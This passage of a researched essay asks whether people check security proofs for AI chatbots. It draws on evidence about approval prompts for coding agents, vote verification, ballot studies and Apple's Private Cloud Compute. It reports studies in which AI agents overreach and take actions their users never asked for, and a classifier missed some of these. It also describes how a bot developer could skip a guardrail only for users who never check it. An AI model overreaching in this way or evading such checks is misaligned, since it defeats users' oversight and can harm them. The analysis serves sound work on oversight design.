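### How far to trust the 13.6 per cent

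Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results and chose which ones to publish. In its announcement, the company promotes auto mode partly because it lets agents work longer without interruption, and reports that business customers who use it produce about 25 per cent more finished code changes.

The testers had less reason to be careful than developers usually do. They were being paid to get through a task in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not affect anything they cared about. Someone whose own files were at stake might well block more than 13.6 per cent.

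Habituation may not explain all of the decline from 17 to 5 per cent. Testers who approve prompts without reading them get through more prompts, so they could be overrepresented among those who reached 50 prompts. Anthropic does not report whether it randomised the position of the dangerous command. Even if it did, that would not fully solve the problem if some testers never reached the later positions.

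The classifier's 89 per cent comes from test commands that were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes are often ambiguous. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In these misses, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It also wrongly flagged 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. According to the article, auto mode cannot replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

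Independent evidence supports the general finding, though not the exact figure. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) readily accepted that people who must approve every few steps will stop checking, even though he had predicted a disaster with coding agents that year and wanted outside confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting malicious instructions.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent that they skimmed them, and 21 per cent that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people tend to overstate how careful they are about security. One interviewee complained that close review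 defeats the purpose of an agent "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Many prompts also give people little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do anything.

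*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these overreaching actions.

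The conditions made checking much easier than in Anthropic's study. There were only 18 prompts, more than a third of them should have been refused, and each described the action in plain language. People also distinguished between the unrequested actions. Of those who approved actions one by one, 88 per cent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 per cent let it announce publicly that they were travelling. So people can exercise some judgement when the requests are few and meaningful.

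The case for handing the check to software is stronger for attestations than for commands, for two reasons. Users can't recognise a wrong measurement, while a developer who reads a dangerous command can see what is wrong with it. Software also only has to compare measurements to check an attestation, whereas Anthropic's classifier must guess at intentions. Because the tasks differ, the 5 per cent figure is evidence of how little protection an app gets from asking for a click each time, but it doesn't estimate how many users would catch a bad proof.

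### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code can also propose a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Users rejected 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of single permission prompts. One possible reason is that a plan appears at a natural pause, covers a whole piece of work and concerns something the user has opinions about. An app might therefore get better decisions by asking people a few important questions instead of many trivial ones.

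However, the figure is weaker evidence for safety than it looks, because users may reject a plan that misses a requirement or chooses the wrong programming library, and rejecting is often how they ask for a revision. Anthropic did not insert dangerous steps into any of the plans, so nobody knows whether users who reject 39 per cent of them would notice a dangerous step.

People can also become more lenient with practice when they make larger decisions, such as whether to approve finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' proposed changes to open-source programs. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 28 to 42 per cent, still far below the rate among Claude Code users, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01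 to 0.79.

Yu and colleagues think reviewers most likely approved more of the agents' code because they became habituated as their workload grew. But the agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their work was sensible, and the researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality. Reviewers did not become more lenient towards human-written code in the same projects, which fits either explanation.

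Yan's experiment more directly tested the idea of giving users fewer decisions. One group approved every action. Another group was prompted only when an AI model referred an action to them. Another set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Who decided what needed approval | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
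|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; every action needed it | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| An AI model | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Showing people fewer prompts did not make them more careful with those that remained. The model forwarded all seven unrequested actions and only three others for approval, so most of the prompts this group saw concerned something worth refusing. Yet the group blocked no more actions than people who saw every prompt. The session may have been too short for the reduction to matter, since people who answer 18 prompts in a couple of minutes have hardly begun to tire of them.

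The group that could set rules did worst, mainly because they avoided making them. They chose "ask" in 114 of 140 cases, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Yan cautions that this group saw a different selection of prompts, and that some were recruited later without random assignment. Still, letting people set the rules did not ensure that they stopped the assistant from overreaching.

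### How often to show a proof

An app should probably check the proof with every reply but not show the result every time. A badge that needs no click takes users little effort, but such a passive sign also gives them very little protection. Seeing it thousands of times could also make them less likely to respond to a failure warning that looks like it. People who want the proof, such as auditors or curious users, could open it from a menu.

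Showing a notice once per session would reduce the repetition, but perhaps not enough. Someone who opens a chatbot five times a day would see about as many notices as the students using the app store saw permission lists, and those students became much less careful within three weeks. A notice that appears only when the user first opens a bot, and again if the bot's filter changes, would be far rarer. It could name the filter and who recommends it, or state that the bot offers no proofs, so that users don't mistake the absence of warnings for a passed check.

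This first notice is the closest equivalent to a plan because it concerns the whole relationship with the bot. Yan's results suggest that the app should not offer "ask me each time" as an easy option. By default, the app could hold back replies that fail the check and let users change the setting if they have a reason.

An app should interrupt users only when a check fails, which should be rare. The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment was also rare, but it appeared in the same kind of box as dozens of harmless ones. A failure warning should therefore look different from everything else in the app. None of these experiments tested warnings that come weeks apart, so designers would have to find out whether people still respond to the fifth or sixth. If most warnings are false alarms, forcing people to read them won't make people believe them.

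The status of a proof might matter most just before an action that is hard to undo. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77 per cent of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent said the same of unexpected requests. If the investor asked an AI agent to move the $20,000, the agent's app would presumably ask for confirmation anyway. That request could show any failed check next to the amount and the recipient, when the investor has the strongest reason to read it.

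## How many people make voluntary checks and how many are needed

Badges, warnings and permission prompts appear whether or not users want them, whereas users of Jin and colleagues' Telegram bot have to request the full proof and test it themselves. Most of them probably never will. But if a developer skips the guardrail for thousands of people, a single user who checks and complains might be enough to expose it. Whether that is realistic depends on how many people check voluntarily.

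### Checking a vote in Estonia

Estonia offers a cryptographic check to everyone who votes online. Estonians have been able to vote online since 2005, and they cast 51 per cent of their votes that way in the parliamentary election of March 2023. ODIHR's *Estonia Parliamentary Elections 5 March 2023* (2023), by an international team of election experts, describes the check. A program on the voter's computer encrypts and signs the vote and sends it to a server. The program then displays a QR code, which the voter can scan with a phone app. The app shows the choice that the server received, so a voter whose computer had secretly changed the vote would see the wrong candidate.

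Voters had 30 minutes to do this in 2023. For the 2027 election, InternetUA's *На парламентських виборах в Естонії можна буде проголосувати й зі смартфона* (2026) reports a limit of 15 minutes and three attempts.

In Estonia, nearly 10 per cent of internet voters verified their vote in the 2024 European Parliament election, the highest rate up to then, according to *I-voting* (2025) by RIA, the state authority that hosts the system. In the local elections of October 2025, there were 270,818 online votes, according to the official election site Valimised.ee (2025). RIA's *Situation in cyberspace* (2025) reports that 45.6 per cent of voters voted online, but gives no figure for verification. If the rate was still about 10 per cent, about 27,000 people verified their vote.

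Ten per cent is a high rate for a voluntary check. People clicked on a source in Google's AI summaries in only 1 per cent of visits. Estonian voters see the code for checking their vote as soon as they finish voting, they can recognise their candidate's name, and they vote far less often than people use chatbots. Chatbot users have none of these advantages, so 10 per cent is probably close to the most a developer could hope for from manual checks.

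Even voters who check their vote correctly can miss a change to it. Estonians may vote online more than once, and only the last vote counts. ODIHR describes how a tampered voting program could exploit this. The program sends the voter's real choice, keeps the data for the QR code and then crashes. The voter assumes that the vote failed and starts again. This time the program sends a different choice but displays the QR code for the first vote, so the phone still shows the candidate the voter chose. ODIHR thinks this would be hard to do on a large scale without anyone noticing, but still considers it a critical deficiency. A chatbot could mislead users in a similar way by supplying a valid proof for a different reply from the one they act on.

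Voters with technical skills could not easily check the program itself. The voting system's developer published its source code before the 2023 election, but ODIHR found too little guidance on how to compile it or confirm that the program people downloaded came from that code. Anyone rebuilding a guardrail's wrapper program to compare hashes would need the same guidance.

Using a second device still makes cheating harder, because a tampered program on the computer cannot alter the app on the phone and needs a trick like the staged crash. Someone who voted and checked on one phone could lose that protection. Estonia's electoral committee decided in October 2026 to allow voting from phones, but a month later the Supreme Court ruled it out for the 2027 election, according to ERR's *Estonia's top court overturns decision to allow mobile device voting* (2026). The Telegram bot has no such separation,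 because the assurance about its answers comes from the bot itself.

### Altered ballots in a mock election

The Estonian figure counts people who looked, but not how many of them would notice a wrong vote and report it. Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues measured looking, noticing and reporting in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* by tampering with ballots.

A ballot-marking device is a touch-screen machine that prints the voter's choices on paper. The voter carries the paper to a scanner, which counts it. If malware makes the machine print the wrong name, a recount of the paper won't reveal the fraud, because the paper is wrong and only the voter knows which candidate they chose.

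The researchers bought used voting machines on eBay, reprogrammed them to change one contest on every printed ballot, and set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in 2019. They told the 241 participants that the study was about the usability of a new voting machine. Participants voted in 13 contests from the city's 2018 ballot, and an observer noted who looked at the printout for at least two seconds. Some groups got no extra help, and others got a sign, an instruction from a poll worker, or a list of candidates to vote for.

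| Help for voters | Participants | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker about the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (three groups) | 91 | 39.7% | 6.6% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Reminder before voting to check the ballot | 30 | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Statement after printing that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92.0% | 16.0% |
| Question after printing: had they reviewed each selection? | 31 | 38.7% | 12.9% |
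| List of candidates and the statement | 13 | 100.0% | 38.5% |
| List of candidates and the question | 21 | 95.2% | 85.7% |

Without help, four in ten people looked, and only about one in six of them reported anything. The sign failed partly because 11 of the 30 people in that group never noticed it, much as people overlook padlocks. A spoken reminder worked better after the ballot was printed than before the person began to vote. The groups were small, so the differences between similar instructions could be due to chance.

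Giving participants a list of whom to vote for made the biggest difference. They could compare the printout with it, whereas the others had to remember 13 choices. Among the 26 people who voted exactly as the list said, 73 per cent noticed the error, compared with one of the eight who departed from it. But the researchers had picked the candidates at random, and participants may have checked carefully because they were following instructions and did not know the names.

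Evidence from a polling place suggests that real voters take no more care than people in the library's mock election, even though a real election matters more to them. In *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*, Appel reports that DeMillo, Kadel and Marks watched voters at the polling place and found that half did not inspect their printouts. The other half looked for an average of 3.9 seconds at a ballot with 18 contests. In the library, people who noticed the error took an average of two minutes between printing the ballot and handing it in.

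Voters seem able to check their ballots. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) reports a mock election with 108 people and concludes that most voters can detect changes but most do not try. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum et al., 2022), people who were required to compare their ballots with the list they had voted from made four mistakes in 1,440 contests.

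A person checking an attestation needs to know the expected value, because the measurement means nothing without it. They could compare two 96-character strings if required to, and would probably do it accurately, but few people would do it voluntarily.

Some participants in Bernhard and colleagues' study also trusted the paper record without checking it. Twelve wrote that having the record reassured them or that they would only be comfortable voting on paper, but only three of the twelve noticed the error on their own record.

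### Licence terms that almost nobody opens

Buying software is closer to everyday use of an AI app than voting is, because voters check something they care about in a place designed for careful choices. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies to see how many opened the licence agreement. One or two in every 1,000 shoppers did, and most of them didn't stay long enough to read more than a small part of it.

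*The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, a 2014 article by the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Alan Schwartz, describes a prize that the company PC Pitstop hid in its licence. A clause offered a reward, possibly money, to a limited number of people who read that far and contacted the company. It took four months for someone to claim the reward, which was $1,000.

Bakos and colleagues argue that people are deterred by the difficulty of reading and understanding the linked material, not by opening the link, which takes almost no effort. An AI app that put its proofs one click away would therefore remove only the smaller obstacle.

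The rate for attestations could be lower than one in 1,000, because a licence, though long and dull, is in a language the shopper can read, and an attestation is not. It could also be higher, because software can reduce an attestation to "passed" or "failed", which nobody can do for a licence.

### When skipping the check is sensible

Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignore security advice are often right to do so, because the advice takes everyone's time but helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. If following the advice lowers a person's yearly chance of harm by Δ*p*, and the harm would mean a loss of *H*, the advice is worthwhile only if the time it takes each year is worth less than Δ*p* · *H*.

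Herley, who worked at Microsoft, applied this to the advice to inspect web addresses for signs of phishing. He used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37 per cent of users a year and supposed that each victim spent ten hours clearing up, which averages about 2.2 minutes a year across all users. Inspecting addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long as it would save if it prevented every attack. To save time overall, users would have to spend less than 0.36 seconds a day on it.

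He was even less impressed by certificate warnings, because he knew of no evidence that one had ever saved anyone from harm. If the chance of harm is close to zero, almost no effort to avoid it is worthwhile.

The argument has limits, and Herley acknowledges some of them. Nobody had good figures for how often most attacks succeeded, and he noted that the paper was not meant to encourage people to ignore security policies. People also differ widely from his average. He found that banks usually refunded victims of online fraud, whereas an investor who follows bad advice from a chatbot gets no refund. Attacks may also be rare partly because some people check. If everyone stopped, attackers would have less to fear and the old victim rate would be a poor guide.

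The same reasoning gives a rule for a single reply from an AI system. Let *p* be the chance that the reply will cause harm, *d* the chance that checking would catch the problem in time, *L* the loss, and *c* the cost of checking. The check pays for itself if

*p* · *d* · *L* > *c*.

If checking takes 30 seconds and the user values their time at $30 an hour, *c* is 25 cents. With a possible loss of $500 and a check that never misses, checking is worthwhile only if more than one reply in 2,000 would cause that loss. The table gives the corresponding thresholds for a slower and a faster check, and for the investor with $20,000.

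| Time per check | Cost | Chance of harm needed, $500 at stake | Chance of harm needed, $20,000 at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, by hand with Amazon's tools | $5.00 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 30 seconds | $0.25 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 3 seconds, with a button | $0.025 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 800,000 |

If somebody tampers with one reply in 100,000, as in the earlier illustration, the 30-second check isn't worthwhile even for the investor, because it saves an average of 20 cents and takes 25 cents' worth of time. A check that only required pressing a button would be well worth doing. The times in the table are guesses, but cutting the effort tenfold has the same effect on whether a check is worthwhile as making attacks ten times as common.

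Assuming that the check never misses overstates its value. A guardrail proof can reveal only whether the filter ran as promised, so the check misses harmful replies from bots that ran their filter properly. If those make up nine in ten harmful replies, the check catches at most one in ten (*d* ≤ 0.1), and the 30-second check with $500 at stake is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above one in 200.

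Checking every reply would take too much time to be worthwhile for nearly anyone. Someone who gets 20 replies a day would spend about 61 hours a year on 30-second checks, worth $1,825 at $30 an hour. A single check when first using a bot is much more worthwhile, because checking any reply will catch a developer who never runs the guardrail, and the user avoids every later loss as well. But a single check gives little protection against a developer who switches the guardrail off a month later.

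### How few checkers might be enough

These calculations include only the benefit to the person who checks. If that person reports a fault and others hear of it, the bot's other users benefit too, without checking anything themselves. People who consider only their own benefit will therefore check less than would be best for everyone. Still, a small number of checkers can benefit many users.

Let *q* be the share of replies that users check, and *r* the chance that someone who checks a faulty reply recognises the fault and reports it. A given faulty reply then leads to a report with probability *qr* and escapes with probability 1 − *qr*. If a developer sends out *n* faulty replies and each has an independent chance of a check, all of them escape with probability (1 − *qr*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one report is

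1 − (1 − *qr*)ⁿ.

The table applies this to the rates at which people made other voluntary checks. Only the ballot experiment measured reporting. The other rows use *r* = 1, which means everyone who looks spots the fault and reports it, so their results are optimistic.

| People behave like | *qr* | Chance of a report from 50 faulty replies | Faulty replies needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
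| Estonian internet voters | 10% | 99.5% | 29 |
| Voters without help in the ballot experiment | 6.6% | 96.7% | 44 |
| Searchers who open a source in an AI summary | 1% | 39.5% | 299 |
| Shoppers who open a licence | 0.1% | 4.9% | 2,995 |

Suppose a service sends a million replies a day and ten of them are faulty. If its users check as often as Estonian voters, someone will very probably report a fault within three days. If they check as rarely as shoppers open licences, a report becomes that likely only after about 300 days, when nearly 3,000 faulty replies will have gone out. In a real example of such a delay, almost nobody read the clause offering PC Pitstop's prize, but with enough customers, somebody eventually did.

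The chance of a fault being reported depends as much on whether users who check recognise and report it as on how many users check. If a tenth of users checked but only one in six of them reported the fault, the same rate as among people who examined their ballots, the chance of at least one report from 50 faulty replies would fall from 99.5 to about 57 per cent. A plain "failed" message should lead more of those who check to report the fault than a ballot printout with one wrong name among 13 contests.

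An app could spread the work by asking users to check one randomly chosen reply in 1,000. Someone who gets 20 replies a day would be asked about every 50 days. If each check takes 30 seconds, that averages 0.6 seconds a day, not far above the time budget that Herley worked out for phishing. Even if every user complied, this would only bring them up to the last row of the table.

### Targets, spared checkers and ignored complaints

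The formula assumes many victims, but a developer or intruder who wants to deceive one person, for example by rewriting a rich client's financial advice, needs only one faulty reply. With *n* = 1, the chance of a report is *qr*, which is 10 per cent if the target is as diligent as the average Estonian voter. Other users' checks do not help, because only the target receives the faulty reply.

The calculation also assumes that each reply is checked independently of the others. Many people either always check or never do, so 50 faulty replies sent to five people are closer to five independent chances of a report than to 50. If a tenth of people check, five chances give a 41 per cent probability of at least one report, compared with 99.5 per cent for 50 chances.

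Attackers can reduce the chance of being reported by choosing their victims. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that malware could avoid voters who seem likely to notice a change, such as those who vote for one party throughout, since a candidate from another party stands out on their printout. It could instead target people who skip contests or use the machine's audio ballot for voters with impaired vision. If an attacker avoided nine in ten of the Estonian-style checkers, the chance of a report from 50 faulty replies would drop to 39.5 per cent.

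The Telegram bot makes such selection easy. It sends the full document only to users who type a special command, so its developer learns who checks and could run the guardrail faithfully for only those people from then on. A user's first check would still be a risk for the developer, who could not produce a valid proof for a reply that had already gone out unfiltered. It would be safer to attach the whole proof to every reply and let the user's device test it without informing the developer.

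Encrypted messaging apps have a check of this less visible kind. Their servers pass on each user's public key, and a dishonest server could substitute its own key and read the messages in transit. In Signal and WhatsApp, two people can display a 60-digit code computed from their keys and compare it when they meet, or scan it from each other's screens. The server does not know beforehand which pairs will compare codes, so it risks exposure with every pair it deceives. But both people have to take part, and the code can also change for harmless reasons, such as when one of them reinstalls the app. Some apps have begun to check keys automatically.

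Reports of wrong ballots also have to lead to action. Of the 44 people who mentioned a discrepancy in Bernhard and colleagues' exit survey, five thought they might have made the mistake themselves. Several others said they wouldn't know what to do about a wrong ballot in a real election. And officials can't tell from one complaint whether the machine changed the vote or the voter forgot what they had chosen.

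Bernhard and colleagues worked out how many complaints a fraud would produce. Let *m* be the winning margin as a share of all votes, and *D* the share of altered ballots that voters catch and correct. Moving a vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so the attacker needs *m*/2 altered ballots to survive and must alter *m*/(2(1 − *D*)) in total. The share of voters who complain is therefore

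*a* = *Dm* / (2(1 − *D*)).

With a margin of 1 per cent and 1,000 voters at each polling place, a correction rate of 80 per cent produces 20 complaints per polling place, which might prompt an investigation, while a rate of 20 per cent produces 1.25. At 6.6 per cent, the rate the researchers found when voters had no help, there would be about one complaint for every three polling places, and the wrong candidate would win.

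They also used the formula to calculate what share of altered ballots voters must catch before officials respond. Rerunning an election is so expensive that officials might first want complaints from 1 per cent of voters. With a margin of half a per cent, voters would have to catch 80 per cent of altered ballots to reach that threshold. They would have to catch 29 per cent to trigger an investigation that starts when 0.1 per cent of voters complain. Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, is more hopeful that officials can find faulty machines through their own audits.

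False alarms would make true complaints about attestations hard to identify. In the earlier example, a service sends a million replies a day, ten of them faulty. If one honest reply in 1,000 also fails its check, and users check a tenth of replies and report every failure, the service will receive about 100 false complaints a day and one true one. The formula gives a 99.5 per cent chance that somebody will have reported a fault after five days, but that report would be one of about 500, and nobody would have a reason to pick it out.

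Bernhard and colleagues recommend that election officials record which voting machine each complaint concerns and collect the records centrally to reveal patterns across polling places. A platform could likewise collect records of each failure, with the bot's name, the measurement and the reason. Fifty complaints about one small bot would then stand out even if thousands of harmless failures were spread across the other bots.

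Telling the affected people directly can also work very well. On the first day of online voting in 2023, Estonia's system used an outdated voter register, and 63 people voted in their old districts. Officials found the mistake and informed these voters, 59 of whom voted again online.

### Can a careful minority discipline a market?

Alan Schwartz and the economist Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that customers who read contract terms protect those who don't, even if the readers never report anything. A seller who cannot tell which customers read the terms has to offer everyone the same ones. If enough customers read them and would go elsewhere, bad terms cost the seller more in lost business than they bring in, so the customers who never read get good terms as well. Lawyers and economists call this the informed-minority hypothesis, and people have often used it to argue against regulation.

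The number of checkers needed depends on how much the seller gains by cheating. Suppose a bot earns its developer $10 a month per user, and skipping the guardrail would save another $1 per user. With 100 users, an honest developer earns $1,000 a month. A dishonest one earns $990 if ten users check and leave, but $1,045 if only five do. The break-even point is one user in 11 checking and leaving, or about 9 per cent.

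Estonian voters would just about meet that threshold. Software shoppers would fall far short. If one in 1,000 reads the terms, honesty is the more profitable choice for a company only when cheating would save it less than about a cent per user. Bakos and colleagues concluded in a 2009 version of their paper that the results cast doubt on the informed-minority mechanism in a market where theorists and courts had relied on it.

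Shoppers can also learn about a licence from a review by somebody who opened it, and the browsing data would not show this. Suppose that one credible report makes every user leave. The developer in the example then loses by cheating as soon as the chance of exposure exceeds 9 per cent. If users check only one reply in 1,000 and report whatever they find, the chance passes that level after 96 faulty replies. A minority too small to have any influence as customers could therefore have considerable influence by reporting what they find, provided that others hear the reports and believe them.

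Schwartz later put less faith in consumers reading contracts. In *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, he and Ayres propose dropping the idea that consumers have a duty to read the whole contract. Companies would find out what terms consumers expect. They could then enforce a term that is worse than expected only if they had disclosed it in a standard warning box, which would list the most important surprises first. Terms that match or exceed expectations would stay out of the box, to save consumers' attention for the worse ones.

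Users are less likely to be surprised by the hash in a guardrail proof than by what the proof leaves out. As with the padlock, they may expect it to cover more than it does. A box under the investor's answer would then contain one line, "Nobody has checked whether this advice is correct."

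## Checks done automatically by browsers, phones and apps

If the user's own phone or browser checked every attestation, users would not have to do it themselves. This would protect even a single user targeted by an attacker, which other users' voluntary checks cannot do. Browsers have long checked website certificates automatically, and some phones now check AI servers. The software compares the server's measurements with those it accepts and refuses to connect unless they match. Users then depend on whoever wrote the software and decided which measurements it accepts.

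### How an iPhone checks Apple's servers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, put its users in the hundreds of millions. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's first description of the system, sets out how a device decides which servers to trust. Suppose a user asks an iPhone to summarise a long email:

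1. For every version of the server software, Apple has already entered the measurements of all the code in a public transparency log. It also publishes the software itself, at most 90 days later, so that researchers can inspect it.
2. When a server starts, its hardware runs only code that Apple has signed, and it measures that code. The server's private key stays inside the chip, where nobody can copy it. The server gives out the matching public key and its attestation.
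3. The phone finds that its own model can't handle the email. It asks Apple's load balancer, the machine that shares out the work, for servers and gets a short list of those likely to be free. The load balancer does not know who is asking, so it can't steer a particular person to a tampered server.
4. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares the attested measurements with the releases in the public log.
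5. The phone encrypts the email and then encrypts the key to it separately for each server that passed. A server that failed gets no usable copy of the key, so it could not read the email even if it received it.
6. The request travels through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. An approved server decrypts the email, returns the summary and deletes the data.

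If no server passes, the phone does not send the email. Browsers usually let users bypass a certificate warning, but Apple's devices send data only to servers that match the log, so the user has nothing to decide.

Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on a Mac and an iPhone and confirmed that a background program validates the attestations and sends the requests. The user doesn't learn whether a request went to the cloud, and no setting restricts the AI features to the device's own model. When the researchers made a device use expired access tokens, it displayed a message that the service was unavailable. Those tokens are separate from the attestation, but a failed attestation might well look much the same to the user.

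Failing closed is tolerable here because the phone has several servers to choose from. In the earlier illustration, one honest reply in 1,000 failed its check. If servers failed at that rate and independently of each other, two in a row would fail for one request in a million. Someone who makes 20 requests a day would see this about once every 137 years. But a shared cause, such as a new release missing from the log, would make all the servers fail at once. Apple runs the servers and writes the phone's software, so it can test the two together before a release. A small developer whose users have many different apps cannot easily do this.

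### What the comparison proves

A match proves which software the server is running, and that software protects the user's privacy if it works as Apple intends. The match does not show that the summary is accurate or safe. All five of Apple's core requirements for PCC concern how the system handles data and how researchers can verify this. When Dittmar and colleagues gave the model thousands of exam questions, it sometimes reasoned in a loop and returned no answer after a median wait of 22 seconds, a failure the phone's check would not detect.

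*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design that comes closer to a safety proof. Each user gets an attestation that links the model, the signed result of its safety test, the prompt and the response. A phone could require this evidence automatically, as it does Apple's, and reject models that fall below a minimum score, though someone would still have to choose the test and the minimum.

PCC's attested code, like WhatsApp's, has had a security flaw that a phone could not detect by comparing measurements. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the flaw compromised PCC's privacy guarantees and that Apple paid the finder $150,000.

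Outsiders also cannot fully establish what the logged software does. Apple publishes the finished programs but only part of the source code, and nobody else can rebuild the programs from source. Dittmar and colleagues found that the live servers skipped some documented checks on access tokens. For example, the published source code validates a signature on one kind of token, but the live servers accepted tokens whose signature the researchers had overwritten with zeros. This check protects the service from misuse, and an attacker would still have needed a second valid token, so skipping it did not expose anyone's email. But the finding shows that a check in published code may not be switched on. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation without changing the checks.

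A phone could check a guardrail proof before the conversation starts, as it does with PCC. If the encrypted connection ended inside the measured wrapper program, every reply that arrived over it would have come from that program, so the phone could check the attestation once per session instead of once per reply. This wouldn't work for the investor on Telegram, whose messages pass through Telegram's servers, so each reply there needs its own signature. A separate signature is also useful to someone who wants to show a reply to a regulator later.

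### Apple's software in Google's data centres

Until June 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* then announced that some new workloads would run on Google Cloud, using NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple devices still trust only software that Apple has approved, and Apple again promised to publish all the programs. It planned to phase in the full protections over the summer, so early users of the preview did not have all of them.

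Apple added two safeguards because it doesn't own these machines. It keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the system. And for any component that could leak user data if compromised, it requires the attestation to use at least two roots of trust (the keys at the end of a chain of signatures) from independent vendors. A stolen signing key from one chip maker should therefore not be enough to pass off a false server as genuine.

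InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asked what would happen to the guarantees if a government made a demand of Google that it could not make of Apple. Google's staff should be unable to read the data through software, but the machines are in Google's buildings. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that TEEs are designed to resist attacks by software and not by someone with physical access, so users have to judge the physical setting separately. A phone can't inspect that setting for its owner. The hardware ledger makes it harder to swap a machine unnoticed, but the owner still relies on Apple and Google to control physical access.

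### Public logs for certificates and message keys

PCC's log follows an older idea from the web, Certificate Transparency. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued themselves a certificate for Google's sites, and somebody used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Most browsers accepted the certificate because DigiNotar was on their lists of trusted authorities. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency to make such certificates visible.

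A certificate authority submits each new certificate to several public logs. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. The website sends these timestamps to the browser with the certificate. Chrome has required them for new certificates since 2018, and Safari and Firefox have also adopted the requirement. The browser checks only the signatures on the timestamps, which is quick. Separate programs called monitors read the logs and alert a website's owner when a certificate for the site's name appears. An owner who did not order the certificate can have it revoked.

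A bank's customers benefit from this system without knowing it exists. However, the system does not prevent wrongly issued certificates, and an attacker can use one until somebody notices it. Website owners who never set up a monitor may never notice.

Someone also has to monitor the logs, because an operator could show one history to a phone and another to researchers. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) calls this a split view. Detecting it in an ordinary log requires someone other than the operator, such as independent witnesses or readers who compare what they see.

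Messaging apps have also automated the check that few users make by comparing 60-digit codes. In a system called key transparency, the company keeps a log of every user's public keys. When Alice writes to Bob, her phone checks that the key she received for him matches the one in the log. Bob's phone checks that the log lists only his own devices' keys under his name. To read their messages, a malicious server would have to put a false key in the log, where Bob's phone would find it, or show the two phones different logs. Apple uses such a log for Contact Key Verification in iMessage. When the feature came out in 2023, users had to switch it on, so it mostly protected people who already cared about security.

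Both systems work well because there is already a known correct answer to check against. A website's owner knows which certificates it ordered, and Bob's phone stores its own keys. A log of guardrail measurements would have no such answer to check against. If a developer logged a new version of the wrapper program, outsiders would see that it had changed, but they would have to read the code to find out whether the filter was now weaker. The log would still stop the developer from giving one victim a secret version, because phones would reject any measurement that was not in the log, and anyone could inspect those that were.

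### Software that skips the check

Users can't see whether their software makes these comparisons properly. *The most dangerous code in the world* (Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, 2012) tested how programs other than browsers validated certificates and found the process "completely broken" in many of them. The faulty software included a Java library for Amazon's cloud service, all the cloud programs built on that library, and the tools that Amazon and PayPal gave online shops for sending customers' payment details.

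Edge (2012), reporting on the study, wrote that the underlying cryptographic libraries were mostly sound, but their interfaces were so badly designed that app developers commonly misused them. One example was curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data. Stenberg (2012) explained in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, a message to other curl developers, that the setting for checking a server's name took three values. Some programmers assumed it was an on-off switch and set it to "true", which the computer read as 1, but the full check required 2.

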